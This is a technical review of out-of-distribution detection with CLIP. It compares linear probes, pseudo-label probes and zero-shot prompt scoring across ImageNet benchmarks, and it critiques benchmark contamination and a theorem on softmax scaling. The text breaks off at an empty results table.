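# Linear Probing versus Zero-Shot Prompting of CLIP for Out-of-Distribution Detection

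## Out-of-distribution detection with CLIP and its two classifiers

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an image belongs to any of a classifier's classes. An ordinary classifier assigns every image to one of its classes, so a bird classifier will label a photo of a tree as some kind of bird. An OOD detector accepts in-distribution (ID) images, which belong to one of the classes, and rejects the rest so that a person or a fallback procedure can handle them.

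*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), a model with an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a vector called an embedding, and training gives matching images and captions similar embeddings. Two ways of making a classifier from CLIP take little compute. A linear probe is a linear layer trained on the embeddings of labelled images while the encoder stays frozen. The zero-shot classifier needs only the class names, which are written into prompts such as "a photo of a cat" and run through the text encoder, and the resulting embeddings serve as the classifier. Both methods give each image one score per class, and out-of-distribution detection uses these scores to try to judge whether the image belongs to any of the classes. Experiments comparing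 the two for this purpose have produced conflicting results about which is better.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

With CLIP, an image is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it belongs to none of the classes named in the task, so the word "distribution" is a little misleading. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes an older usage in which an OOD image came from a different distribution than the training data, or was one that the model could not or should not generalise to. That definition stops making sense for CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs from the internet. Its training set very probably contained many wolves, but a wolf is still OOD if the task names ten classes and "wolf" is not among them.

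*Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai et al., 2022) defines in-distribution (ID) classes by the classification task, regardless of what the model saw in pre-training. Whether an image is ID therefore depends on the list of class names. A photograph of a wolf is out-of-distribution if "wolf" is not on the list, and becomes ID if it is added. A pencil drawing of a dog stays ID as long as "dog" is on the list, because covariate shift changes how images of a known class look without changing the class.

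### CLIP's training

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 image-caption pairs. The image encoder computes features for each image, a linear projection maps them into a space that images and texts share, and the result is scaled to length 1. Captions go through the same steps with their own encoder and projection. With all vectors at length 1, the dot product of an image embedding $x_i$ and a text embedding $y_j$ is their cosine similarity. The loss for the image side is

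$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i\cdot y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i\cdot y_j/\tau)}$$

which amounts to a quiz: given this image, pick its caption out of the $N$ captions in the batch. A mirror-image loss asks for the right image given a caption, and CLIP minimises the average of the two.

Training adjusts the temperature $\tau$ along with the model's other parameters, and it ended at 0.01. Dividing by 0.01 makes a difference of 0.05 between two cosine similarities a difference of 5, which the softmax turns into odds of roughly 150 to 1. The loss rewards only *relative* closeness, so a caption can be quite far from its image as long as the other captions are farther away.

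### Two classifiers, one formula

The zero-shot classifier repeats the training quiz with class prompts in place of captions. Radford and colleagues point out that this is a multinomial logistic regression with normalised inputs, normalised weights, no bias and a temperature. Both classifiers therefore fit the same form,

$$\text{logits} = Wz + b,$$

where $z$ is the image embedding, $W$ has one row per class, and a softmax over the logits gives class probabilities.

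Training fits the probe's $W$ and $b$ to labelled images by minimising the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p_{y}(z)$, where $p_y$ is the softmax probability of the correct class $y$. In the zero-shot classifier, row $k$ of $W$ is $t_k/\tau$, where $t_k$ is the text embedding of the prompt for class $k$, the bias $b$ is zero, and $z$ has length 1.

The decision boundary between classes $i$ and $j$ is the set of embeddings for which their logits are equal:

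$$(w_i - w_j)\cdot z + b_i - b_j = 0.$$

Both classifiers separate any two classes with a flat boundary, so a detector that measures an image's distance from these boundaries can work with either. Without a bias, the boundary passes through the origin, so the length of $z$ doesn't affect which class is predicted, though it does affect the size of the logits and therefore most measures of confidence.

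For the versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a vision transformer, Radford and colleagues trained their linear probe on the features before the projection into the shared image-text space. Because the projection is linear, one can map the zero-shot classifier's text embeddings back through it and still compare two linear classifiers on the same features. But the projection can discard directions in the features that only the probe can then use.

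### The gap between images and texts

There is generally no reason for the learned row for "cat" to end up near the text embedding of "a photo of a cat", because image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 image-caption pairs with CLIP and found a distance of 0.82 between the centre of the image embeddings and the centre of the caption embeddings, on a sphere of radius 1. Each encoder's embeddings also fill only a narrow cone. The average cosine similarity between CLIP's text embeddings was 0.51, whereas vectors pointing in random directions would average about 0.

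Researchers disagree about why the modality gap exists. Liang and colleagues trace it to initialisation. Two encoders with different random weights start out with embeddings in different cones, and the contrastive loss then keeps them apart. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that the gap still appears after training in an idealised set-up that removes these initial differences, and attributes it to contrastive training itself. Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, ran what looks like the cleanest test. They gave two encoders identical starting weights and fed both augmented views of the same handwritten digits, so the embeddings overlapped well at the start. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets separated as soon as training began. They argue that moving the two sets apart shrinks the denominator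 of the loss because it is an easy way to lower similarity to all the wrong matches at once. These were tiny models trained on digits, so the result may not carry over to CLIP, although CLIP also finished training at a temperature of 0.01.

The modality gap is also not clearly a defect that needs fixing. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) notes that two earlier studies tried to narrow it after training and reported worse downstream performance in some cases, whereas Mager and colleagues improved zero-shot classification by fine-tuning CLIP with a modified loss.

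A zero-shot classifier can work despite the gap between image and text embeddings because its predictions depend only on the differences between text embeddings. We can write each text embedding as $t_k = m + d_k$, where $m$ is the average over all the class prompts. For an image embedding $z$, the logit for class $k$ is then $(m\cdot z + d_k\cdot z)/\tau$. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax.

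The probe's rows have a different origin, and a little calculus shows it. For a single image the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to row $k$ is $(p_k - 1)z$ if the image belongs to class $k$ and $p_k z$ if it doesn't. If training also penalises $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert W\rVert^2$, as the regularised regression of Radford and colleagues does up to a choice of constants, then setting the gradient to zero gives

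$$w_k = \frac{1}{\lambda N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\mathbf{1}[y_i=k]-p_k(z_i)\big)\,z_i .$$

So a learned row is a weighted sum of *image* embeddings, with positive weights on images of its own class and negative weights on the rest. Each image's weights sum to zero across the classes, so the rows also sum to zero and have no common part like $m$. A learned row and a text row for the same class can therefore point in quite different directions and still separate the classes in much the same way.

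In practice, the zero-shot classifier and the linear probe also separate classes somewhat differently. The text encoder receives only words, which can be ambiguous. ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, has two classes called "crane", one for the machine and one for the bird. The probe learns whatever distinguishes the labelled images, including accidents of how the images were collected. When Radford and colleagues fitted a probe on ImageNet, accuracy there rose by 9.2 percentage points over the zero-shot classifier, to 85.4%, while average accuracy on seven other collections of natural images fell slightly.

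### From logits to a decision

An OOD detector reduces the logits $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_K$ to a single score and rejects the input if the score falls below a threshold. Three simple scores are common in this literature, and by convention a higher value means the input is more likely ID.

- Maximum softmax probability (MSP): $\max_k \, e^{\ell_k}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. This is the standard baseline.
- Maximum logit: $\max_k \ell_k$.
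- Energy score: $\log\sum_k e^{\ell_k}$.

(Maximum concept matching, the score that Ming and colleagues proposed for CLIP, is MSP over image-text cosine similarities, normally with the temperature set to 1.)

The scores can rank the same images differently. Suppose three images have logits (4, 1, 1), (14, 11, 11) and (4, 4, 4). MSP depends only on differences between logits, so it gives the first two images the same value, 0.91, and the third 0.33. The maximum logit is 14 for the second image and 4 for the other two. Energy is about 4.1, 14.1 and 5.1, so it ranks the third image above the first, even though the third image's logits are all equal. The gap matters here because the shared term $m\cdot z$ in the zero-shot logits has no effect on MSP but shifts the maximum logit and the energy by an amount that varies from image to image. Comparing a probe that uses one score with a zero-shot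 classifier that uses another therefore mixes the effect of the classifier with the effect of the score.

Two metrics summarise how well a score separates ID from OOD images. FPR95 is the share of OOD images wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of the ID images; lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image; 50% is chance. Take ten images with these scores:

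| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| OOD | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% of them means accepting all five, so the threshold has to drop to 0.30. Three of the five OOD images score above that, so FPR95 is 60%. AUROC is the share of ID-OOD pairs in which the ID image scores higher, which is 21 of 25, or 84%. If the lowest ID score rose from 0.30 to 0.55 and nothing else changed, FPR95 would fall to 20%, while AUROC would rise only to 92%. FPR95 is very sensitive to the lowest-scoring ID images, which is one reason the two metrics sometimes favour different detectors.

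Setting a threshold this way requires ID images, which complicates the term "zero-shot". Miyai and colleagues define a zero-shot OOD detector as one that uses no ID images in training or at inference, though it may train on other data and modify the class names freely. They count a method that consults a few ID images for reference, even without training, as few-shot. By this standard, MSP on the zero-shot classifier qualifies as zero-shot, but a probe trained on ImageNet images does not. Strictly speaking, though, only the MSP score is zero-shot, because choosing a threshold with a known acceptance rate requires some ID images. Ming and colleagues, for example, choose their threshold so that a high fraction of ID data, such as 95%, scores above it.

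### The usual test sets, and what is wrong with them

Most large-scale comparisons use ImageNet as the ID dataset, with its 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images. The OOD images usually come from four collections: iNaturalist (10,000 photographs of 110 plant species), SUN and Places (roughly 10,000 images each, from 50 kinds of scene), and Textures (5,640 images of 47 patterns). Miyai and colleagues remark that these collections are semantically far from ImageNet, which may make their images easy to detect as OOD.

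Worse, many of the images aren't OOD. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of several OOD test sets and counted those that show an object from an ImageNet class. They found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of the Textures images and only 2.5% of the iNaturalist plant images. Some of the overlap is between class labels (Places has "hayfield", ImageNet has "hay"), and some is incidental, like the zebras in the Textures category "striped". Their survey did not include SUN, but Adaloglou, Michels and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting Contrastive Language-Image Pretrained (CLIP) Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, suspect that its classes also overlap with ImageNet's.

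The effect on scores is large. Suppose the contaminated images scored just like ordinary ImageNet images. Then a flawless detector would get an FPR95 of about 57% on Places and an AUROC of about 70%. Published results are a good deal better than that: the largest probe that Adaloglou and colleagues trained reached 37% and 92%. This is less reassuring than it sounds. If nearly 60% of Places contains ImageNet objects and the detector accepted only 37% of the images, it must have rejected at least a third of the images that do contain such objects, and the benchmark credited it for every one. (Presumably many of those objects are small, half hidden or in the background.)

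The contamination also biases comparisons between detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues show a photograph of a flying fox with oranges, an ImageNet class, behind it. A strong vision transformer recognised the oranges with high confidence, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, and the benchmark counted the image as correctly rejected. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the contaminated images, FPR95 fell by more than half in some cases, and the better of two detectors improved more than the MSP baseline did. In a comparison between a probe and text prompts, contamination probably penalises whichever is better at recognising ImageNet objects in a cluttered scene. Adaloglou and colleagues dropped Places from one of their comparisons for this reason.

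As a replacement, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and inspected every image themselves. A larger clean set, ImageNet-OOD, has 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025). NINCO is used as a near-OOD test because many of its classes closely resemble ImageNet ones. For example, the Galápagos fur seal looks much like a sea lion, and a donut looks like a bagel. The best detector that Bitterwolf and colleagues tried, a vision transformer with no CLIP training, still accepted 98% of the fur seals and 84% of the donuts as in-distribution. Zero-shot CLIP did worse on NINCO than classifiers trained on ImageNet. However, those classifiers had all their weights trained, so we can't yet tell from this result how a linear probe on frozen CLIP features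 would compare.

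## Maximum concept matching against a probe on ImageNet

Ming and colleagues compared zero-shot text prompts with a linear probe on ImageNet, using CLIP's image encoder for both. The prompts detected OOD inputs better than the probe under one OOD score and worse under another.

Their zero-shot detector scores images by maximum concept matching (MCM), with the prompt "this is a photo of a ..." for each of the $K$ classes. If $s_i(x)$ is the cosine similarity between image $x$ and the prompt for class $i$, the score is

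$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x)=\max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{s_j(x)/\tau}},\qquad \tau=1.$$

The detector assigns each image whose score reaches the threshold $\lambda$ to the class with the highest similarity. CLIP's own classifier uses the same formula with $\tau=0.01$, which multiplies the similarities by 100 before the softmax.

The probe was trained on ImageNet's labels, and its logits were scored with MSP and energy. CLIP-B is a smaller version of CLIP and CLIP-L a larger one. The detection figures are averages over iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures, and all figures are percentages.

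| Encoder | Classifier and score | ID accuracy | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B | Text prompts, MCM | 67.01 | 42.74 | 90.77 |
| CLIP-B | Probe, MSP | 79.39 | 59.89 | 82.04 |
| CLIP-B | Probe, energy | 79.39 | 35.92 | 92.26 |
| CLIP-L | Text prompts, MCM | 73.28 | 38.17 | 91.49 |
| CLIP-L | Probe, MSP | 84.12 | 53.71 | 85.68 |
| CLIP-L | Probe, energy | 84.12 | 29.42 | 93.50 |

The probe is 11 to 12 points more accurate than the prompts, and its accuracy doesn't depend on the OOD score, because both scores are computed from the same logits. But changing the score changes the probe's FPR95 by 24 points, while the probe with its better score differs from MCM by only 7 to 9 points. A reader who saw only the MSP rows would conclude that training on ImageNet improves classification but makes detection much worse.

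Ming and colleagues lean towards that conclusion, listing among their contributions that MCM reached an AUROC of 91.49% on ImageNet, "outperforming methods that require training". However, the energy score on a probe reached 93.50% with the same encoder and 92.26% with the smaller one. MCM did beat the other trained detectors they tried. MOS, which fine-tunes an image network called BiT, reached 90.11%, and a large vision transformer with all its weights trained reached 88.96%.

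The results are less uniform across individual test sets than in the averages. With CLIP-B, the energy probe beat MCM on all four sets. With CLIP-L, the probe's FPR95 was far lower on iNaturalist (10.62% against 28.38%) and Textures (44.35% against 59.88%), slightly lower on Places, and slightly higher on SUN (30.46% against 29.00%). The iNaturalist result is the most reliable because that set has little contamination, and Places may well understate the probe's advantage.

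### What the softmax does to similarities

Ming and colleagues attribute the results to the difference between CLIP's similarities and a trained classifier's logits. Nearly all the similarities they observed lay between 0.1 and 0.3. An OOD image tends to have roughly equal similarities to all the class prompts, while an ID image has one that stands out from the average. With many classes, though, the top similarity overlaps considerably between ID and OOD images, and they argue that the softmax magnifies the difference. When they used the maximum similarity without the softmax as the score on ImageNet, CLIP-B's FPR95 rose from 42.74% to 69.08% and its AUROC fell from 90.77% to 83.59%.

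The softmax helps by reordering the images, not by magnifying the score. FPR95 and AUROC depend only on how a score ranks the images, so stretching the score changes neither. The softmax also doesn't stretch the score much at $\tau=1$. In an experiment with 100 classes, the threshold that accepted 95% of ID images was about 0.011, and perfectly equal similarities would give an MCM score of 0.010. A short calculation shows how the order changes.

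Let $g_j=s_{\max}-s_j$ be the gap between the highest similarity and that of class $j$. Dividing the numerator and denominator of MCM by $e^{s_{\max}/\tau}$ gives

$$S_{\text{MCM}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j e^{-g_j/\tau}}.$$

With $\tau=1$ and gaps of at most about 0.2, $e^{-g_j}\approx 1-g_j$. If $\bar s$ is the mean similarity over all $K$ classes, the sum of the gaps is $K(s_{\max}-\bar s)$, so

$$S_{\text{MCM}}\approx\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1}{1-(s_{\max}-\bar s)}.$$

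This increases with $s_{\max}-\bar s$, so at temperature 1 MCM ranks images approximately by the maximum similarity minus the mean. The leading correction to $\log S_{\text{MCM}}$ is half the variance of the similarities. For similarities between 0.1 and 0.3, this correction is at most 0.005, so it can only change the order of images whose values of $s_{\max}-\bar s$ are already close. Higher temperatures make the approximation more accurate, which fits the finding of Ming and colleagues that temperatures from 0.5 to 100 perform about equally well.

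Here are three images and three classes:

| Image | Similarities | Maximum minus mean | MCM, $\tau=1$ | MCM, $\tau=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.354 | 0.9996 |
| B | 0.24, 0.23, 0.22 | 0.010 | 0.337 | 0.665 |
| C | 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.067 | 0.355 | 0.500 |

Image A matches one class clearly better than the others, while image B matches all of them about equally. A ranks above B at both temperatures. The gap between their scores is 0.017 at one temperature and 0.33 at the other, but this doesn't affect their order. Temperature does change the rank of image C, which matches two classes well and a third badly. It might show a dog that could belong to either of two similar breeds. C ranks highest of the three at temperature 1 but lowest at 0.01, below even B, because a sharp softmax takes account only of the classes that match nearly as well as the best one.

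The mean $\bar s$ is the shared term $m\cdot z$, the image's similarity to the average class prompt. MCM at temperature 1 removes nearly all of this term's effect.

Measurements in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* show why this helps on ImageNet. Its CLIP-B logits are similarities multiplied by 100. Before that scaling, ImageNet images have an average similarity of 0.308 to the top class and 0.173 to the others. Textures images average 0.287 and 0.189, so they resemble the other classes slightly more than ImageNet images do. The average top similarities of the two sets differ by 0.021, and subtracting the mean of the other classes widens this gap to 0.037. For iNaturalist the gap grows only from 0.043 to 0.049, yet the softmax halved FPR95 there, from 61.66% to 30.91%. The subtraction presumably also removes a lot of variation between images that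 is unrelated to the classes.

The same paper proposes a score called LogitGap, the top logit minus the mean of the others. It proves that LogitGap's false positive rate is no higher than MCM's if $\tau>2(K-1)$, which is 1,998 for ImageNet. This result is weaker than it looks because the two scores rank images almost identically at such temperatures. To illustrate what softmax loses, the paper gives the logits (0.5596, −0.9808, −0.9808) and (0.9783, −0.6311, −0.4976), which both have a maximum softmax probability of 0.70, but both also have a LogitGap score of 1.54. In practice, the method differs from MCM because it averages over only the highest-ranked classes, 200 out of 1,000 in the basic ImageNet version.

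Removing the shared term can also make detection worse. Ming and colleagues got an FPR95 of 0.14% from the maximum similarity and 1.70% from MCM when the ID dataset was Oxford-Pets, a collection of cat and dog breeds. Because every class is a pet, the average prompt means something like "a pet", and similarity to it is good evidence that an image isn't a plant or a fabric. The average of 1,000 assorted ImageNet prompts has no such specific meaning. Ming and Li (2023), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, found the same pattern with zero-shot CLIP. MCM was worse than the maximum similarity on Oxford-Pets (3.02% against 0.07%) and much better on Caltech-101, a varied collection of objects (15.28% against 37.96%).

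### What it does to the logits of a probe

According to Ming and colleagues, cross-entropy training reverses the effect. The loss penalises flat logits, so a trained classifier already puts the correct logit well above the rest. A softmax over these logits produces overconfident predictions on OOD images, and Ming and colleagues cite earlier work in which energy beat MSP for this reason.

MSP and energy can rank the same two images in opposite orders. Suppose an ID image fits two similar classes equally well and has probe logits (6, 6, −12), while an OOD image vaguely resembles one class and has logits (4, −2, −2). These logits are made up for illustration. MSP is 0.50 for the ID image and 0.995 for the OOD image, so it wrongly ranks the OOD image as more likely to be ID. Energy is 6.7 for the ID image and 4.0 for the OOD image, which is the correct order. MSP is low for the ID image because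 two classes split the probability, and this presumably happens often on ImageNet, which has many similar classes.

Both sets of logits average zero, as a probe's logits do, up to a constant, when training penalises the size of the weights. The top logit is therefore also its margin over the average, and energy stays close to the top logit when a few classes dominate. So energy on the probe and MCM at temperature 1 both measure roughly how far the best class scores above the average class. MSP on the probe measures the best class's lead over its closest rivals, much as MCM would at a temperature of 0.01.

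If this is right, a sharp softmax is a bad score for either classifier on ImageNet, and the training loss matters mainly because it determines how sharp the softmax is. Some evidence supports this. Ming and colleagues also tried scoring the text classifier by the difference between its two highest similarities, which ignores every class but the top two. This did badly, with an FPR95 of 89.19% and an AUROC of 70.22%. Ming and Li use the name "MSP" for MCM at CLIP's default temperature of 0.01, and found it weaker than MCM on several fine-tuned versions of CLIP. Dividing the probe's logits by a large temperature before the softmax would test the explanation directly, but Ming and colleagues don't report doing this.

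Using energy for both classifiers wouldn't make the comparison fairer, because energy computed on text similarities keeps the shared term. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested zero-shot CLIP-B on NINCO, ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O. Energy had the lowest average AUROC of the three simple scores, at 74.8%, compared with 77.0% for the maximum logit and 77.2% for MCM. The softmax's large advantage on the older test sets nearly vanished on these.

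Energy does not always work better than MSP for a probe, as it did on ImageNet. Ming and Li trained a probe on Caltech-101 with 16 images per class and got an FPR95 of 14.04% with MSP and 21.37% with energy. (Zero-shot MCM, at 15.28%, was about level with MSP.) Most of the difference came from iNaturalist, where the probe accepted 33.77% of the images with energy and 11.79% with MSP. AUROC differed by less than a point. A network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, also had a lower FPR95 with MSP (37.17%) than with energy (48.25%), while AUROC was practically equal. One possible explanation is that close rivals are less common in these two datasets because they have far fewer classes than ImageNet, but neither experiment tested this.

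### The theorem on softmax scaling

Ming and colleagues support their argument with a theorem about the text classifier. The theorem compares a detector that accepts images with an MCM score above $\lambda$ with one that accepts images with a maximum similarity above $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$ ("wo" for "without softmax").

The theorem assumes that OOD images have fairly flat similarities. Let $s_{(1)}$ and $s_{(2)}$ be an image's highest and second-highest similarities. There must be a $\delta>0$ such that, with probability 1, an OOD image satisfies

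$$\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\neq (1)}\big(s_{(2)}-s_i\big)<\delta .$$

In words, the classes other than the top one are on average less than $\delta$ below the runner-up. Theorem 3.1 then states that

$$\text{FPR}(\tau,\lambda)\le\text{FPR}^{\text{wo}}(\lambda^{\text{wo}})\quad\text{for every}\quad \tau>T=\frac{\lambda(K-1)\,(\lambda^{\text{wo}}+\delta-s_{(2)})}{K\lambda-1}.$$

The proof takes an OOD image that MCM wrongly accepts and shows that the other detector accepts it too. Acceptance by MCM means that $\sum_j e^{-g_j/\tau}<1/\lambda$. Because $e^{x}\ge 1+x$, it follows that $\sum_j g_j>(K-1/\lambda)\tau$. The assumption limits the same sum to less than $(K-1)(s_{(1)}-s_{(2)}+\delta)$. Putting the two together,

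$$s_{(1)}>s_{(2)}-\delta+\frac{(K-1/\lambda)\,\tau}{K-1},$$

and when $\tau>T$ the right-hand side is larger than $\lambda^{\text{wo}}$.

To check the condition, Ming and colleagues used ImageNet-100 (100 randomly chosen ImageNet classes) as ID data and iNaturalist as OOD data. They read approximate values off plots of the scores: $\lambda^{\text{wo}}\approx0.26$, $\delta\approx0.03$, $s_{(2)}\approx0.23$ and $\lambda\approx0.011$. These give $T\approx0.65$. Since their temperature of 1 is larger, they conclude that the softmax is provably better here.

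The rounding leaves less room than that suggests. The denominator is $100\lambda-1$, a small difference between two nearly equal numbers, and a threshold reported as 0.011 could lie anywhere from 0.0105 to 0.0115. Over that range $T$ falls from about 1.25 to 0.46. The condition fails if the true threshold is below about 0.0106, so it probably does hold, but two significant figures can't establish it. (The other three inputs are rounded as well.)

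The phrase "for every $\tau>T$" also makes temperature look more important than it is, because $\lambda$ itself depends on $\tau$. Let $g$ be the value of maximum minus mean that 95% of ID images exceed. At temperatures of 1 or more, $\lambda\approx(1+g/\tau)/K$, and substituting this gives

$$T\approx\tau\cdot\frac{\lambda^{\text{wo}}+\delta-s_{(2)}}{g}.$$

$T$ therefore rises in proportion to $\tau$, so raising the temperature can't satisfy the condition. The condition roughly requires $g>\lambda^{\text{wo}}+\delta-s_{(2)}$. In the check by Ming and colleagues, the right-hand side is 0.06 and $g is about 0.10, though with rounding $g$ could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.15.

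With all 1,000 ImageNet classes, $\delta=0.03$ looks too small. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports an average top similarity of 0.265 for iNaturalist images and an average of 0.179 for the remaining classes. With $\delta=0.03$, the top similarity would have to exceed the second-highest by more than 0.05 on average. That is a decisive lead at CLIP's own temperature, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that OOD images have flat similarities. On Oxford-Pets, the softmax also raised the average FPR95, so the theorem's conditions can't hold for all four of those test sets. The measured drop on ImageNet, from 69.08% to 42.74%, is much better evidence for the softmax than the theorem is.

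### Food-101, similar classes and Waterbirds

Three smaller experiments also bear on what training does to detection, but it isn't clear that all of them involve a linear probe. Ming and colleagues say that they trained a linear layer on frozen features for ImageNet. For the others they write only of "fine-tuning" or "fine-tuned CLIP", and their appendix doesn't specify which layers they trained. (It does say that they trained the whole vision transformer for one of the ImageNet baselines, which isn't a CLIP model.)

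On Food-101, a dataset of photographs of 101 dishes, fine-tuning raised ID accuracy from 86.3% to 92.5%. Detection hardly changed, with an AUROC of 99.5% for the fine-tuned model with MSP and 99.4% for MCM. It had almost no room to improve, since plants, scenes and textures are easy to tell from food. The result therefore shows little more than that fine-tuning did no harm on an easy task.

A harder test used classes that resemble each other. ImageNet-10 has ten classes, including a Siamese cat and a Swiss mountain dog, and ImageNet-20 has twenty related ones, including a timber wolf and an Arctic fox. With ImageNet-10 as ID and ImageNet-20 as OOD, MCM had an FPR95 of 5.00% and the fine-tuned model with MSP 9.38%. With ImageNet-20 as ID instead, the two were nearly equal, at 12.91% and 12.51%, although *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports 22.60%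 for MCM on the same task. Ming and colleagues don't report results for these fine-tuned models with the energy score, which improved the probe's results on ImageNet.

The largest difference was on Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a classifier can do quite well by looking at the background. The OOD images are similar backgrounds without a bird. The fine-tuned model with MSP wrongly accepted 39.57% of them and MCM only 5.87%, with AUROCs of 90.99% and 98.36%. Ming and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which teaches the model to associate water with waterbirds, so that it confidently classifies an empty lake as a waterbird.

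That explanation is stronger than it would be on ImageNet, because with two classes the softmax temperature doesn't affect how images are ranked. The maximum softmax probability is $1/(1+e^{-|\ell_1-\ell_2|})$ at temperature 1, and at any temperature it increases with the absolute difference between the two logits. If both detectors used the dataset's two labels, MSP and MCM were effectively the same score, and the gap must come from changes that fine-tuning made to the decision boundary or the features.

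But using labelled images from this dataset did not always cause the problem. Ming and colleagues also tried the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average training image of the nearest class, accounting for how the features vary together. It uses the Waterbirds training images and no text, and its FPR95 was 2.21%, better than MCM's. But on ImageNet, its AUROC was 73.14%, against 90.77% for MCM with the same encoder.

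## Training a probe without labels: pseudo-label probing

Unlike text prompting, a supervised probe uses a large set of ID images and a human label for each of them. If the probe detects OOD images better, either the images or the labels could be the reason. Adaloglou and colleagues separated the two with pseudo-label probing (PLP), which trains a linear layer on the same images but takes the labels from CLIP's text encoder.

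### The procedure

PLP begins with the zero-shot classifier. CLIP's text encoder embeds six prompts per class, such as "a photo of a ..." and "a blurry photo of a ...", and the mean of the six normalised embeddings, $t_k$, stands for class $k$. Each training image $z_i$ then gets the label of the most similar class,

$$\hat y_i=\arg\max_k \cos(z_i,t_k),$$

and a linear layer learns to predict these pseudo-labels from the image features. Some pseudo-labels are wrong, and the layer learns from those too. For comparison, Adaloglou and colleagues trained a supervised probe on ImageNet's own labels, which they treat as an upper bound for PLP. Across ten runs the standard deviation was below 0.01 points, so random variation in training doesn't explain the differences below.

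The text encoder is not used after training. The layer turns each test image into logits, and either the energy score or the relative Mahalanobis distance turns the logits into an OOD score.

PLP trains without labels, but its images came from ImageNet's training set, which people had assembled for exactly these 1,000 classes. Images collected from a real camera would include some OOD ones, and PLP would give each of those an ID label.

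### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Relative Mahalanobis distance adjusts the Mahalanobis score that Ming and colleagues tried on Waterbirds and ImageNet. Let $z$ be the image's feature vector (or its logits), $\mu_c$ the mean of class $c$, and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the training vectors around their own class means, pooled over all classes. The ordinary distance from class $c$ is

$$\text{MD}_c(z)=(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

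The relative version computes the same quantity once more with the mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ of all the training vectors together, ignoring classes, and subtracts it:

$$S_{\text{RMD}}(z)=-\min_c\big(\text{MD}_c(z)-\text{MD}_0(z)\big).$$

The subtraction removes the effect of oddities unrelated to the classes. Suppose two classes of equal size are centred at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), each with a variance of 1 in each direction. Across both classes together, the first coordinate has a variance of 10 and the second still has a variance of 1. An image at (3, 3) matches the first class's centre in the first coordinate but is unusual in the second, perhaps because of odd lighting. An image at (0, 0) is halfway between the classes. Both have a Mahalanobis distance of 9 from the nearest class. But $\text{MD}_0$ is 9.9 for the image at (3, 3) and 0 for the image at (0, 0), so their relative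 scores are 0.9 and −9, and the image at (3, 3) correctly ranks as more likely to be ID.

The relative version beat the plain one by an average of 10.75 AUROC points over four pairs of datasets, in tests with the largest encoder, human labels and no trained layer.

### Results for four encoder sizes

Adaloglou and colleagues used four CLIP models whose image encoders range from 86 million parameters (ViT-B) to 1.8 billion (ViT-G). ViT-B and ViT-L are OpenAI's original models. ViT-H and ViT-G were trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of two billion image-caption pairs, so ViT-H differs from ViT-L in training data as well as size.

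The tables give AUROC with FPR95 in brackets, both in percent, for ImageNet as the ID dataset. Both probes use the energy score.

| ViT-B | Zero-shot softmax | Pseudo-label probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 89.55 (52.15) | 93.36 (47.70) | 95.72 (24.36) |
| SUN | 91.93 (40.34) | 88.69 (58.15) | 90.03 (50.30) |
| Textures | 86.82 (55.36) | 86.44 (54.63) | 88.10 (50.97) |
| NINCO | 72.44 (83.09) | 75.65 (81.93) | 79.23 (78.31) |

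| ViT-L | Zero-shot softmax | Pseudo-label probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 90.99 (48.30) | 95.40 (27.24) | 97.89 (8.65) |
| SUN | 93.91 (29.83) | 91.05 (44.99) | 91.91 (41.42) |
| Textures | 85.42 (57.93) | 88.22 (46.75) | 90.27 (44.14) |
| NINCO | 78.47 (74.72) | 83.83 (71.95) | 86.32 (67.05) |

| ViT-H | Zero-shot softmax | Pseudo-label probe | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|
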